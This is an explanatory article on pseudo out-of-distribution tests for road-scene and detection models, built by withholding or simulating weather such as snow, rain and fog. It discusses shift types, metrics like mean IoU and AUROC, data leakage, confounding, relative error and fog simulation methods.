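# Pseudo out-of-distribution tests built from weather conditions, and whether they predict real novelty

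## What a pseudo out-of-distribution test is

Developers normally check a machine-learning model on examples set aside from the same collection it was trained on, which works as long as the inputs it later receives resemble that collection. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test measures the model on inputs that differ from its training data in some systematic way. In a *pseudo* out-of-distribution test, the tester creates that difference from material already at hand, either by withholding a known condition from training, such as snow, fog, a season or a class of storm, or by altering images to imitate one. The tester then treats the result as a stand-in for inputs that nobody has seen. Researchers use this design for driverless-car cameras and weather forecasting, among other things. How good the stand-in is depends partly on what the tester wants to predict.

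A *pseudo-OOD set* is test data that differ from the training data because the tester withheld or imitated a condition already known. For example, the developers of a model that assigns every pixel in a car-camera photograph to a class, such as road, car, pedestrian or sky, might have 10,000 labelled photographs, 1,000 of which show snow. If they train the model only on clear-weather images and then test it on the snow images, those 1,000 photographs form a pseudo-OOD set, and snow is a *withheld condition*. If they instead used a filter to add flakes to clear images, snow would be a *simulated condition*.

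Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, ran a test of this form with a detector, a model that draws boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. They used BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos with notes on the weather and time of day. They trained the detector on clear-weather images and tested it separately on clear, rainy and snowy images.

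### Two kinds of shift

P(x) is how often each kind of input x occurs, and P(y|x) is how probable each answer y is given x. The *training distribution* is the combination of the two that produced the training data. In the example, x is a photograph and y is the correct labelling of its pixels. Photographs of snow-covered streets in heavy snowfall have a P(x) of practically zero in the training data, but a much higher P(x) in a Norwegian January.

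The pictures can change without changing the correct answers. A car under ten centimetres of snow is still a car. A change in P(x) that leaves P(y|x) the same is called a *covariate shift*. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines the term this way, and most of the field agrees. However, if a picture could never have occurred in training, the training data do not determine P(y|x) for it. In practice, "the same" means that a human annotator would apply the same labelling rule to the new picture as to the old ones.

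*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines *semantic shift* as the appearance of things that belong to none of the classes in the training labels. If a moose walks onto the road and the list of classes contains no animals, even a very good model cannot label it correctly, because the correct label is not on the list. Under covariate shift, a correct label is still available.

Papers differ on the formal definition of semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines it as a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays fixed. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues) allows both to change when unseen categories appear. For road scenes, a change in both is the more natural reading, since a new object such as a moose changes the image as well as the correct label.

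Snow normally counts as a covariate shift, but this depends on the list of classes. ImageNet-21K, a very large image collection, has "snow" as a label. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out that the same snow may be background in one dataset and a class in another. Real winter photographs also contain snowploughs and people pulling sledges, which a list of classes made from summer images may lack. A set of withheld snow images is therefore likely to mix a large covariate shift with a small semantic one, and a single score does not separate them.

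### Why the set is only "pseudo"

The snow images are new to the model but not to the tester, who knew that snow exists, had labelled pictures of it, and chose it over other conditions. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) calls novelty an "agent-specific concept" because an object may be new to one agent and familiar to another. A pseudo-OOD test uses conditions that the tester knows about but the training data lack.

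*Real novelty* is an input met in use that differs from the training data in a way the tester did not choose or foresee. This is close to the definition in SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. According to *NovPhy* (2023), which builds on that programme, SAIL-ON counts a situation as novel if it violates the stated or unstated assumptions in an agent's model of the world. Even a familiar type of weather can be novel in this sense. Michaelis and colleagues open their paper with an invented traffic disaster in which driverless cars trained on the common types of weather brake suddenly one November afternoon because the snowflakes are far larger than any in their training data.

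More test data cannot remove the difference between a pseudo out-of-distribution test and real novelty. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) argues that if someone can construct the novel situations, or list the transformations that lead to them, those situations form "by definition, a closed world". Withholding ten weather types instead of one only makes that closed world larger. But this is an argument about definitions. Artificial tests can still be informative, as crash tests with dummies are, and the argument leaves open how well results from the closed world carry over to real novelty.

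In *ponzi schemes as a demonstration of out of distribution*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, TFD compares a model that has passed many shift tests to Bernie Madoff's fund, which paid its clients through more than a decade of varied markets and collapsed in 2008. TFD argues that results on the shifts researchers happened to study have their own out-of-distribution problem, and that robustness within one class of shifts "counts for nothing" if the actual shift lies outside it. That last claim is too strong as a general rule, since a model that copes with snow may well cope better with sleet or volcanic ash too. But TFD is right that such a transfer needs its own evidence, or some assumption about which shifts will occur.

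The choice of condition also directly affects the score. Mukhoti and colleagues cite a detector of unfamiliar images, based on an image model called a Vision Transformer, that scored about 96% at separating two collections of small object photographs and above 99.5% at separating object photographs from house numbers. They call the usual pairings of datasets relatively arbitrary and see no guarantee that performance on them generalises to the real world.

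The terminology is inconsistent. Mukhoti and colleagues use "proxy OoD dataset" for a test set, roughly what "pseudo-OOD set" means here. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022), an "OOD proxy" is a stand-in distribution in the detector's formula. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) uses "pseudo-OOD" for artificial samples used to train a detector, such as sentences with some phrases replaced. *Improving Uncertainty Calibration via Prior Augmented Data* (2021) also generates pseudo-OOD data for training, and acknowledges that nobody can be sure where real OOD data will come from. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) withholds known categories, calls them simulated OOD data, and tunes a detector on them. "Quasi-OOD" has no settled use and is best read as a synonym for pseudo-OOD.

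These differences matter when reading a result, because data used to train or tune a system no longer test it on anything new. Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types of OOD data in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* for a similar reason. They warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general.

### What the test measures

A snow test can check two things: whether the model still works in snow, and whether a *monitor* raises an alarm. A monitor scores how unlike the training data each input looks and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The dangerous case is when the model fails and the monitor raises no alarm. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes how a failure can go unnoticed when there is no separate monitor and the only warning sign is the detector's own confidence.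 On a badly degraded image, the detector may find nothing and report high confidence that there is nothing to find.

The two aims also conflict, because a good road-scene model should give the same output with or without snow, while a good monitor should react to the snow. A monitor that reacts to snow will not necessarily react to an unfamiliar object such as a moose. Researchers therefore score the two aims separately.

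The simplest measure of the model is *accuracy*, the share of its answers that are correct. Accuracy can be very misleading for road scenes. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, of which 980 are road and 20 belong to a pedestrian. A model that labels every pixel as road misses the pedestrian but has an accuracy of 98%.

*Intersection over union* (IoU) corrects for this by scoring each class separately. Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the model marks 80 pixels as pedestrian, 60 of them correctly. The two areas share 60 pixels (the intersection) and together cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 (the union), so the IoU is 60/120, or 50%. *Mean IoU* (mIoU) is the plain average over classes. If the IoU is 90% for road, 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians, the mIoU is 70%.

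A mean IoU can hide large differences between classes. *Contrastive Model Adaptation for Cross-Condition Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) reports that a model with no adaptation to bad weather reached a mean IoU of 60.7% over 19 classes in real fog, with individual classes ranging from 93.4% for sky down to 30.1% for fences. In *Cityscape-Adverse* (2024), which edits clear images to look like other conditions, simulated snow cut the IoU for terrain from 64.8% to 5.4% and for motorcycles from 66.5% to 20.7%. The drop for terrain alone would lower a 19-class mean by only about three points.

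A related measure for detectors, *average precision*, is higher when the detector finds more of the objects, places the boxes more accurately and draws fewer false boxes. It also runs from 0 to 100%.

The standard measure for monitors is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the monitor gives a random shifted image a higher score than a random normal one. Suppose two clear images receive scores of 0.2 and 0.5, and two snow images receive 0.4 and 0.9. The snow image has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a snow image and a clear one, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 75%. A monitor that guessed at random would be expected to get 50%.

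AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not determine the score at which the monitor should raise an alarm. Becker and colleagues set that threshold on clean images so that an acceptable share of them would trigger a false alarm, and they note that changing the camera may require a new threshold. A high AUROC on snow also does not imply that the model does badly in snow, because a monitor can reliably flag images that the model handles well.

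### Predicting the level and predicting the rank

If a pseudo-OOD score carries over to real novelty, it may do so in a weak or a strong sense. *Level prediction* uses the score to predict how well one model will do on new inputs. *Rank prediction* uses the scores of several models to predict which will do best. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) similarly distinguishes judging whether a model's OOD performance is good enough from comparing models with one another.

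This example uses three invented road-scene models, scored by mean IoU. After the snow test, volcanic ash covers the streets, which no one had planned for.

| Model | Clear weather | Withheld snow | Ash (unforeseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 65 | 45 |
| B | 75 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 55 | 35 |

The snow scores were 20 points higher than the ash scores for every model, but they correctly identified A as the best. A test can also predict the scores closely and get the ranking wrong. If the snow scores had been 61, 60 and 59 and the ash scores 59, 60 and 61, each snow score would have been within two points of the ash score, but the ranking would have been exactly reversed.

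The benchmark by Michaelis and colleagues shows both patterns, though only between clean and artificially corrupted images. They tested detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, before and after applying 15 kinds of corruption, including snow, fog and blur. Four of the detectors were versions of Faster R-CNN that differed only in the backbone, the part of the network that first processes the image. Their average precision was 36.3, 38.5, 40.1 and 41.3% on clean images, and 18.2, 20.9, 22.3 and 23.4% on corrupted ones. Each lost about 18 percentage points, and their ranking stayed the same. Cascade R-CNN, a different design, ranked second among the five on clean images, with 40.4%. On corrupted images it scored 20.1%, below two detectors it had beaten on clean ones. Rankings may be more stable among similar detectors than across different designs, but one exception is weak evidence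 for that.

The prediction that matters depends on the decision. An engineer choosing between two models for next winter needs only the rank. A company or regulator deciding whether a car may drive in unfamiliar conditions needs the level, because the top-ranked model may still be unsafe.

### Why weather

Weather is the usual choice partly because it is convenient. Driving datasets such as BDD100K already have weather labels, so a tester can find the snowy images without looking at every one. Snow and fog return each year, so the tester can collect more images and repeat the test. Anyone can also check a label by looking at the photograph to see whether it is snowing.

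*IDD-AW* (2023) tested models on recorded bad weather in unstructured traffic. In snow, the best model pre-trained on ordinary driving data reached a mean IoU of only 32%, which the paper describes as unusable.

But ordinary weather is easier to use. Michaelis and colleagues note that data for unusual conditions are hard to get, that researchers have already modelled many common conditions, and that nobody can foresee every condition a car will meet. A tester who depends on labelled archives will therefore find plenty of examples of snow and fog to withhold, but far fewer of sandstorms.

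## Building a test by withholding recorded weather

Ordinary bad weather is easier to find than sandstorms, but most driving archives still hold little of it. *ACDC* (2021), which presents a dataset of adverse driving conditions, notes that clear daytime images dominate most prominent datasets, including Cityscapes and KITTI. The supply also depends on the task. *RaidaR* (2021), a paper about a dataset of rainy streets, counts about 5,800 rainy images in BDD100K, but only 253 of them have a class label for every pixel. *A-BDD* (2024) puts the number of rainy images with pixel labels below 100, and the number of foggy ones below 20. These counts are small for a test. In a set of 20 foggy images, one wrong weather label affects 5% of the data.

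### From labelled drives to a test set

The tester first chooses a label to separate normal images from withheld ones. This is often a weather label included in the dataset, as in BDD100K. Seeing Through Fog, a dataset recorded in bad weather, has labels for dense fog and heavy snow.

Labels can also come from an instrument. For *Uncertainty-Aware Weather-Related Road Surface Condition Classification*, a master's thesis written with the Swedish company Klimator, Bergman and Kulaglic (2026) used photographs from a car with lasers underneath that measured the road surface. They labelled an image dry if all its laser readings were dry, wet if at least 90% were wet, and snowy if at least 80% were snow. They trained a classifier on these three classes and withheld slush, which they defined as at least 40% slush readings and no more than 10% dry, wet or snow. A looser cut-off would have given them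 more slush images, but also more that look like snow or a wet road.

The label also determines which kind of shift the test contains. Withheld snow is mostly a covariate shift, but slush is a semantic shift because it is not one of the classifier's three surfaces. Only a monitor can do well on slush images.

Next, the tester should divide the recordings into training and test data by drive, not by frame, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Klimator's camera took ten pictures a second, or one every two metres at 72 km/h. Bergman and Kulaglic skipped 40 metres after each image they kept, but found that even these images looked almost identical. They therefore put all images from the same hour into only one of the training, validation and test sets.

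If frames had been assigned at random instead, with 80% going to training, the chance that both of a test frame's immediate neighbours fell outside the training data would have been 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test frames would have had a near-copy in the training data, so the model could have done well on them partly by memorising the street.

In a weather test, such leakage mostly distorts the baseline. All the snow images are in the test set, so the near-copies shared by the training and test sets are clear-weather images. They raise the clear-weather score and make the drop in snow look larger than it is. Leakage can also raise the snow score and make the drop look too small. If it began to snow halfway through a drive, splitting only by weather label puts the first half in the training set and the second in the test set. The snow images may then show a street the model was trained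 on, perhaps with the same lorry ahead.

Many images are borderline. Becker and colleagues found that the "rainy" label in BDD100K includes scenes with very weak signs of rain, such as a wet road under a dry sky. They removed these by hand and kept only images with obvious effects, such as rain streaks, poor visibility or water on the windscreen. They checked the rain images in Seeing Through Fog in the same way. They used only the dense fog, heavy snow and heavy rain from a third dataset, DSERT-RoLL, which grades its weather by severity.

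Becker and colleagues describe this selection as intentionally conservative. It suits their purpose of testing whether a monitor can separate clearly normal images from clearly bad ones, but it leaves out borderline conditions such as drizzle, which are also part of driving. Because these cases are hard to classify, leaving them out probably makes a monitor look better than it would over a whole rainy autumn. It probably also makes a road-scene model look worse, since only the worst weather is left. The test also gives no direct evidence about the borderline cases, where a model may already be making mistakes without the monitor raising an alarm.

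The tester must also keep the discarded images out of the training data. If 2% of 10,000 "clear" training images show rain, the model has trained on 200 rainy images, more than *A-BDD* found in the whole pixel-labelled part of BDD100K.

Developers then train the model without the withheld condition, which they must also exclude when preparing the data. They usually rescale inputs using an average and a spread computed over a dataset. If they compute these over all the images, the brightness of snow affects the inputs even though the model never trains on snow. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, a study that withholds seasons from climate models, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) compute the rescaling values from the training group alone and monitor training on a validation set from that same group. Choosing between versions of a model by their snow scores would also break the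 rule, because it would use the withheld images to select the model.

Finally, the tester measures the model on the withheld condition and repeats the procedure with a different one, because a single withheld condition gives only one example of a shift, and snow, for instance, may be unusually easy or hard. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues train on each group in turn and test on all of them. With clear weather, rain, fog and snow, this would give four models and sixteen scores, twelve of them on a condition the model had not trained on. A tester can also train on three conditions and withhold the fourth. This is closer to what a developer would do before releasing a product, since few would train on only one of the four conditions they had recorded. The two versions can give quite different results, because snow may differ less from the training data when that data includes rain and fog.

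### The Diverse Weather Dataset

One widely used benchmark does not rotate the conditions at all. Wu and Deng (2022), in *Single-Domain Generalized Object Detection in Urban Scene via Cyclic-Disentangled Self-Distillation*, set the task of training a detector on one condition so that it works in many unseen ones. Their Diverse Weather Dataset always uses clear daytime images for training. *CD-FKD* (2026), which tests a newer training method on it, gives the sizes:

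| Condition | Images | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime, clear | 19,395 | Training |
| Daytime, clear | 8,313 | Testing |
| Night, clear | 26,158 | Testing |
| Dusk, rainy | 3,501 | Testing |
| Night, rainy | 2,494 | Testing |
| Daytime, foggy | 3,775 | Testing |

The task is to detect seven classes of object, such as cars, people and buses. Separate scores for each condition are more informative than a combined score. Clear nights account for 73% of the images in the four withheld conditions, so a combined score would mostly measure how well a detector works in the dark.

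The table also limits what a tester can conclude about rain. A clear day and a rainy night differ in both light and weather, so it is better to compare clear nights with rainy nights, whose labels differ only in the rain. There are no clear-weather dusk images to compare with the rainy ones, so a tester can't tell how much of a drop in score at dusk comes from the rain and how much from the low light.

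Some of the weather in the Diverse Weather Dataset is also artificial. *Object-Aware Domain Generalization for Object Detection* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) lists the dataset's three sources as BDD100K, Foggy Cityscapes and Adverse-Weather. Foggy Cityscapes consists of clear photographs from Cityscapes with computer-generated fog added. The dataset therefore tests detectors partly on withheld conditions and partly on simulated ones, although its results usually appear under a single heading.

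### What else changes with the weather

Mixing sources also makes it harder to isolate the effect of weather. The BDD100K videos come from diverse locations in the United States, according to Robohub's *BDD100K*. Cityscapes comes mostly from German cities and was filmed with a different camera. If a detector trained on sunny American streets does badly on Foggy Cityscapes, the cause may be the fog, the camera or the German streets. Statisticians call this *confounding*, which means that possible causes change together, so the data cannot show which one had the effect.

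Confounding can occur even within a single dataset. Snow falls only in some regions, and it comes in months with short days. Drivers slow down in heavy rain, and some cyclists stay at home. If the IoU for bicycles falls in a rain test, the reason may be that the remaining bicycles are further away or partly hidden. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that natural weather is "entangled" with the content of the scene and the way it was recorded. They removed doubtful images, but this does not solve the problem.

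More careful data collection can remove some of the confounding. *RaidaR* contains 58,542 rainy and 18,895 sunny images of streets in one region, Metro Vancouver, filmed with one type of camera platform on the car's roof. If a model were trained on the sunny images and tested on the rainy ones, the test images would not come from a new type of camera or a new country. The time of day, season and traffic could still differ.

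Another remedy is to measure the other changes separately. Suppose a model has a mean IoU of 80% on clear days in its home city, 70% on clear days in a second city, and 55% in fog in that second city. The change of city accounts for 10 of the 25 points lost, which leaves 15 for the fog. Without the clear-day score from the second city, the whole drop could be mistaken for the effect of fog. The subtraction assumes that fog would lower the score by about as much in the home city.

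The 2017 paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA used a version of this design. It trained driving systems in one virtual town under four weather settings, then tested them in a second town, under two new weather settings, and with both changes at once. Testing each change separately is easy in a simulator, where any weather can be combined with any town, but real recordings rarely allow it. Shifts, a 2021 collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, includes a task of predicting how nearby vehicles will move. The training data for this task come from Moscow without precipitation, while the shifted data include other cities as well as rain and snow. A poor score on the shifted data as a whole therefore does not show whether the city or the precipitation caused it.

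How much confounding matters depends on what the tester wants to know. A team that wants to fix its model in fog needs to know whether fog is the problem. For predicting performance under real novelty, a confounded test could even be better, because real novelty will also bring several changes at once. Volcanic ash, for example, would cover the streets, dim the light and change how people drive. But a tester who reports a confounded result as the effect of fog is making a claim that the data do not support.

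### When the model has already seen the snow

Even if a tester removes every snow image from the driving data, the model may already have trained on snow. Developers usually start with a network that has trained on a large general collection of images, a step called *pretraining*, and then continue training it on their own data. The detector in *CD-FKD* starts with ImageNet weights, and Bergman and Kulaglic also started with a pretrained network.

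The detectors that Becker and colleagues used had already been trained on COCO, whose classes include skis and snowboards, so they had almost certainly seen many snowy scenes. The test still counted clear images as normal and snowy images as shifted. Snow was not new to the detectors, but the combination of heavy snowfall, a road and a car-mounted camera may have been.

Some newer methods go further and deliberately simulate the withheld conditions for training. *Object Style Diffusion for Generalized Object Detection in Urban Scene* (2024) uses an image generator to turn clear daytime scenes into clear nights, rainy nights, rainy dusks and foggy days. These are the four test conditions of the Diverse Weather Dataset, on which the paper evaluates its detector. The detector has seen none of the test photographs, but its developers knew the test conditions and prepared it for them. Lee and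 colleagues object to a similar feature in an earlier method, which needs text describing the target conditions. Their own method uses no such prior knowledge.

Exposure to a weather condition in training does not guarantee a better score on it. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Let Synthetic Data Shine*, added generated fog and rain directly to clear daytime training data. The detector improved little on real fog and rain, and in some cases it got worse. They found that the generated images looked realistic but formed unusually tight clusters in the network's internal representation, so the images covered too little of the variety in real weather. They report large gains with a method that corrects for these differences.

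Earlier exposure to the withheld weather is a serious problem for rank prediction. If only one of two methods was trained on generated fog, it may rank higher in fog because its developers knew that fog was on the test. That advantage may disappear in a dust storm, which neither method was trained on. The ranking would be much more useful if each entry listed which conditions the model saw in pretraining, which ones its developers generated, and which ones it had never seen. For very large pretraining collections, often nobody knows which conditions the data includes.

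Training from random weights would solve the problem in principle, but it would usually produce a weaker model than the one the developers intend to use. It would then be hard to predict the intended model's behavior from a test of the weaker one.

### A harder condition is not the same as a shift

Even if the split is clean and the model has never seen fog, a higher error in fog does not prove that unfamiliarity caused it, because fog also hides objects. A pedestrian 80 metres away may leave no usable trace in the image, and a model trained only on fog would miss that pedestrian too.

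To separate the two effects, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues compare the model with one that has trained on the condition in question. In words, their *relative error* is:

e = (error of the model trained elsewhere) / (error of a model trained on that condition)

Both models face the same test images. If e is 1, training elsewhere cost nothing. If e is 2, it doubled the error.

Suppose a model trained in clear weather has an error of 0.10 on clear images and 0.30 on foggy ones. This looks like a threefold loss. But a model of the same design trained on fog has an error of 0.24 in fog, so e is only 0.30/0.24, or 1.25. The threefold increase is the product of two factors:

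0.30/0.10 = (0.24/0.10) × (0.30/0.24) = 2.4 × 1.25

The factor of 2.4 reflects how much harder fog is than clear weather, even for a model trained on fog. Only the factor of 1.25 comes from the shift. More foggy training images would probably remove most of that 25% but little of the rest, for which the car may need a different sensor or a lower speed.

The comparison can also reveal a shift that doesn't show in the raw scores. Suppose the clear-weather model has an error of 0.10 on both clear and overcast days, but a model trained on overcast days has an error of only 0.05 on overcast days, because the soft light casts no confusing shadows. Then e is 2. The clear-weather model's error stayed the same despite the shift because overcast days are easier.

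The ratio is reliable only if the model in the denominator has had enough training data from the withheld condition. *A-BDD* found fewer than 20 foggy images, and a fog-trained model that relied on them would perform very poorly. If its error were 0.40, e would be 0.75, and training on fog would seem to make a model worse in fog. A fair comparison trains both models on the same amount of data and tests them on drives that are in neither training set.

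Even with plenty of data, e can fall below 1. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found such cases and suggest that, for some quantities a climate model predicts, another season may provide better training data than the season being tested. Something similar could happen with weather. A model might learn the shape of a bicycle better from clear images than from images in which fog hides half the bicycle.

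Small inaccuracies in the two measurements can also change e considerably. If each measured error in the fog example could be off by 0.02, e could be anywhere from 0.28/0.26 to 0.32/0.22, or about 1.08 to 1.45. The shift could therefore be raising the error by as little as 8% or as much as 45%.

Raw error in fog is a better guide than the ratio for choosing between two models or deciding whether either may drive in fog, because a model with a low ratio can still be unsafe or worse than another model. Suppose a second model has an error of 0.36 in fog and its fog-trained version has 0.32. Its ratio is about 1.13, lower than the first model's 1.25, but it makes more mistakes in fog.

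The ratio is most useful for comparing shifts, because it keeps a hard condition from being mistaken for a large shift. It cannot be computed in advance for real novelty, because the denominator requires a model trained on the unforeseen condition.

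## Building a test by simulating weather

Recordings rarely show the same street, with the same traffic, in both sunshine and fog. Simulation makes such pairs easier to get, because a tester can add fog to an existing scene. The usual methods are image filters, physical formulas, full simulators and generative models. Of the first three, filters use the least physics and simulators the most. Generative models instead learn from photographs what bad weather looks like.

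### Filters with severity levels

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) presents a set of image filters that many later tests reuse. The filters cover 15 "common corruptions" in four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital faults such as heavy compression. The weather group consists of snow, frost, fog and brightness. Each corruption has five severity levels, so the paper's benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 75 altered versions of each test photograph from ImageNet. A model has to name the object in each version.

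The filters alter a photograph without accounting for how far away objects are. The fog filter, for example, blends a random cloudy texture into each photograph, with a different texture each time, so a lorry 200 metres away can come out clearer than a bicycle ten metres away.

Some corruptions hide more than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. A model's *corruption error* is:

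CE = (sum of its error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same five)

ResNet-50, a newer classifier, has a corruption error of 66% for fog, 75% for frost and 78% for snow. The fog figure means that it makes about two-thirds as many mistakes in fog as AlexNet does. This ratio resembles the relative error of Stanley-Clamp and colleagues, but AlexNet had not trained on fog either, so the ratio can't show how many of the mistakes come from unfamiliarity.

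Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a version that subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing. By that measure, the ResNet models were hardly more robust than AlexNet. They made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mostly because they were more accurate overall.

The loss also depends on the original images. In the COCO tests by Michaelis and colleagues, which used the same 15 corruptions, one Faster R-CNN detector kept half of its clean average precision. On Cityscapes street scenes, a detector of the same design kept only 33%, falling from 36.4% to 12.2%. The researchers note that Cityscapes contains many small objects. The loss measured on one dataset therefore poorly predicts the loss on another, even when the simulated weather is identical.

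### A formula for fog

Real fog hides a distant car more than a near one. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, reproduced this effect with a standard formula from optics:

I = J·t + L·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness of a pixel in the clear photograph, and I is its brightness in the foggy one. The distance from the camera to the object is d, and β is the density of the fog. L is the *airlight*, the brightness of the fog itself. The *transmission* t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and fog replaces the rest with airlight.

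Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, the airlight is 200, and β is 0.02 per metre. At 50 metres, t is exp(−1), or about 0.37, so the coat's brightness becomes 37 + 126 = 163. At 150 metres, t is exp(−3), so 5% of the original signal remains and the brightness is 195, close to the fog's 200.

The formula also gives the loss of contrast. If the pedestrian's trousers have a brightness of 60, they differ from the coat by 40 in clear air. Fog adds the same airlight to both, which cancels in the subtraction and leaves a difference of 40t. That is about 15 at 50 metres and 2 at 150 metres.

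Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 0.05, which works out as 2.996/β. They call it fog only when visibility is below one kilometre, so β must be at least about 0.003. Sakaridis and colleagues made five versions of their dataset, Foggy Cityscapes. For the same coat at 50 metres, the formula gives:

| β (per metre) | Visibility | Contrast left at 50 m | Brightness of the coat |
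|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 78% | 122 |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 61% | 139 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 37% | 163 |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 22% | 178 |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 5% | 195 |

These severity levels have a physical unit, so a developer can compare a visibility of 150 metres with weather station records. "Fog, level 3" in ImageNet-C does not correspond to any particular visibility.

However, the formula needs a distance for every pixel. Software can estimate distance from the pairs of photographs in Cityscapes, taken by two cameras side by side, but the estimates contain large holes and errors. Sakaridis and colleagues divided each image into small patches and fitted a flat surface to each patch with good measurements. They gave each badly measured patch the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour.

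Any remaining mistake in the distances changes the fog. If the software places the coat at 150 metres when it is really at 50, the coat's brightness becomes 195 instead of 163 and the pedestrian nearly disappears. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids this by applying the formula to computer-drawn streets, whose exact distances are known. It reports that the resulting fog looks far more realistic than the fog in Foggy Cityscapes.

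### What the formula omits

Even with perfect distances, the formula assumes that fog has the same density everywhere, but real fog drifts in banks. If the first 25 metres in front of the camera were clear and only the next 25 foggy, the coat would have a brightness of 139, not 163. The formula also assumes the same airlight across the whole image, which Sakaridis and colleagues say is generally valid only by day. At night, headlights and street lamps light up the fog around them.

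Sunshine is also a problem, because most Cityscapes photographs show a clear sky and their sharp shadows look wrong under fog. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore selected 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled images, all with an overcast sky and a plausible estimate of the airlight. They also added fog to 20,000 other images without this selection, accepting less realism for more variety.

*A-BDD* notes that Foggy Cityscapes also lacks a grey sky, blur that changes with distance, and halos around lights. The fog in *A-BDD* adds the grey sky and the blur. Its rain includes streaks, wet roads, puddles and drops on the lens. It simulates only daytime weather because its methods do not work well at night.

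Weather also impairs the camera. In *Multi-weather city*, Mușat, Fursa and colleagues mention condensation that blurs the lens and raindrops on the windscreen that act as a second lens. They also note that snow can cover the lane markings.

Simulated fog leaves out how people respond to fog. Adding it to a clear-day photograph doesn't move the cars, slow them down or switch on their headlights. This removes one source of confounding, but it makes the test less like real fog.

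### Simulating the whole scene

A full simulator draws the scene from a three-dimensional model, so distances and labels are exact and the tester can choose the weather separately. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) used AirSim, an open-source simulator for drones and cars, to build a dataset called MDS-A. A simulated drone photographed a city from above at random positions, and settings controlled the amount of rain, snow, fog, dust and falling maple leaves. The sets of images show different places in the city, but weather is the only systematic difference between them.

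They made six training sets of 1,000 images each. One had no weather effects, and each of the other five had one strong effect and the remaining four at low settings. They trained a separate detector on each set, then tested all six on three mixed sets in which several effects could be strong at once. The table gives their *F1* scores, which combine the share of a detector's boxes that are correct with the share of objects it finds. A perfect score is 1.

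| Training weather | Same weather | Mixed set 1 | Mixed set 2 | Mixed set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effects | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Maple leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The no-effect detector and the fog-trained detector scored almost the same when each was tested in the weather it was trained in. In the first mixed set, the fog-trained detector scored 0.55 and the no-effect detector 0.31. The snow set probably also contained some light fog, rain, dust and leaves, so the snow-trained detector was trained on at least a little of every effect in the mixtures. The results therefore don't establish that training in one kind of bad weather helps in all kinds. A stricter test would set the four effects other than snow to zero in the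 snow set.

Changing the weather in a simulator produces only a covariate shift. In *MUAD*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) added a semantic shift by placing unknown objects in simulated road scenes. Their software models light from the sky to the camera sensor and simulates individual raindrops, with sizes and speeds based on observations of real rain.

The 3,420 training images in MUAD show normal weather and leave out nine object classes, including bicycles, trains, bears and moose. The 6,501 test images form seven subsets. Six combine normal, medium or heavy weather with the presence or absence of unknown objects, and the seventh has the sun directly overhead. Testers can therefore measure the effects of weather and unknown objects separately, which is hard with real winter photographs.

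One road-scene model had a mean IoU of 69% in normal weather without unknown objects. It scored 57% with unknown objects, 23% in heavy weather, and 19% with both. Heavy weather lowered the score much more than unknown objects did, but this is partly due to the measure, since fog can affect nearly all of an image and an unknown object such as a moose covers only part of it.

Simulation introduces its own shift, because simulated streets do not look like photographs. Franchi and colleagues found that a model trained on MUAD had a mean IoU of 17% on real Cityscapes images, compared with 77% for a model trained on Cityscapes. Adjusting the colours of the MUAD images to match Cityscapes raised the MUAD model's score to 32%.

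The shift from photographs to simulated images is probably large too. A developer who trained a model on photographs should therefore test it first in simulated clear weather, for the same reason that a fog test in a second city needs a clear-day score from that city.

Most of these test sets switch directly from clear to bad weather, but fog on a real road may thicken slowly. In an older paper, *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) used video drives that changed gradually. They generated 27 clear daytime drives in the simulator CARLA, then edited the images with software called Automold to increase the rain, fog, snow or darkness as each drive went on.

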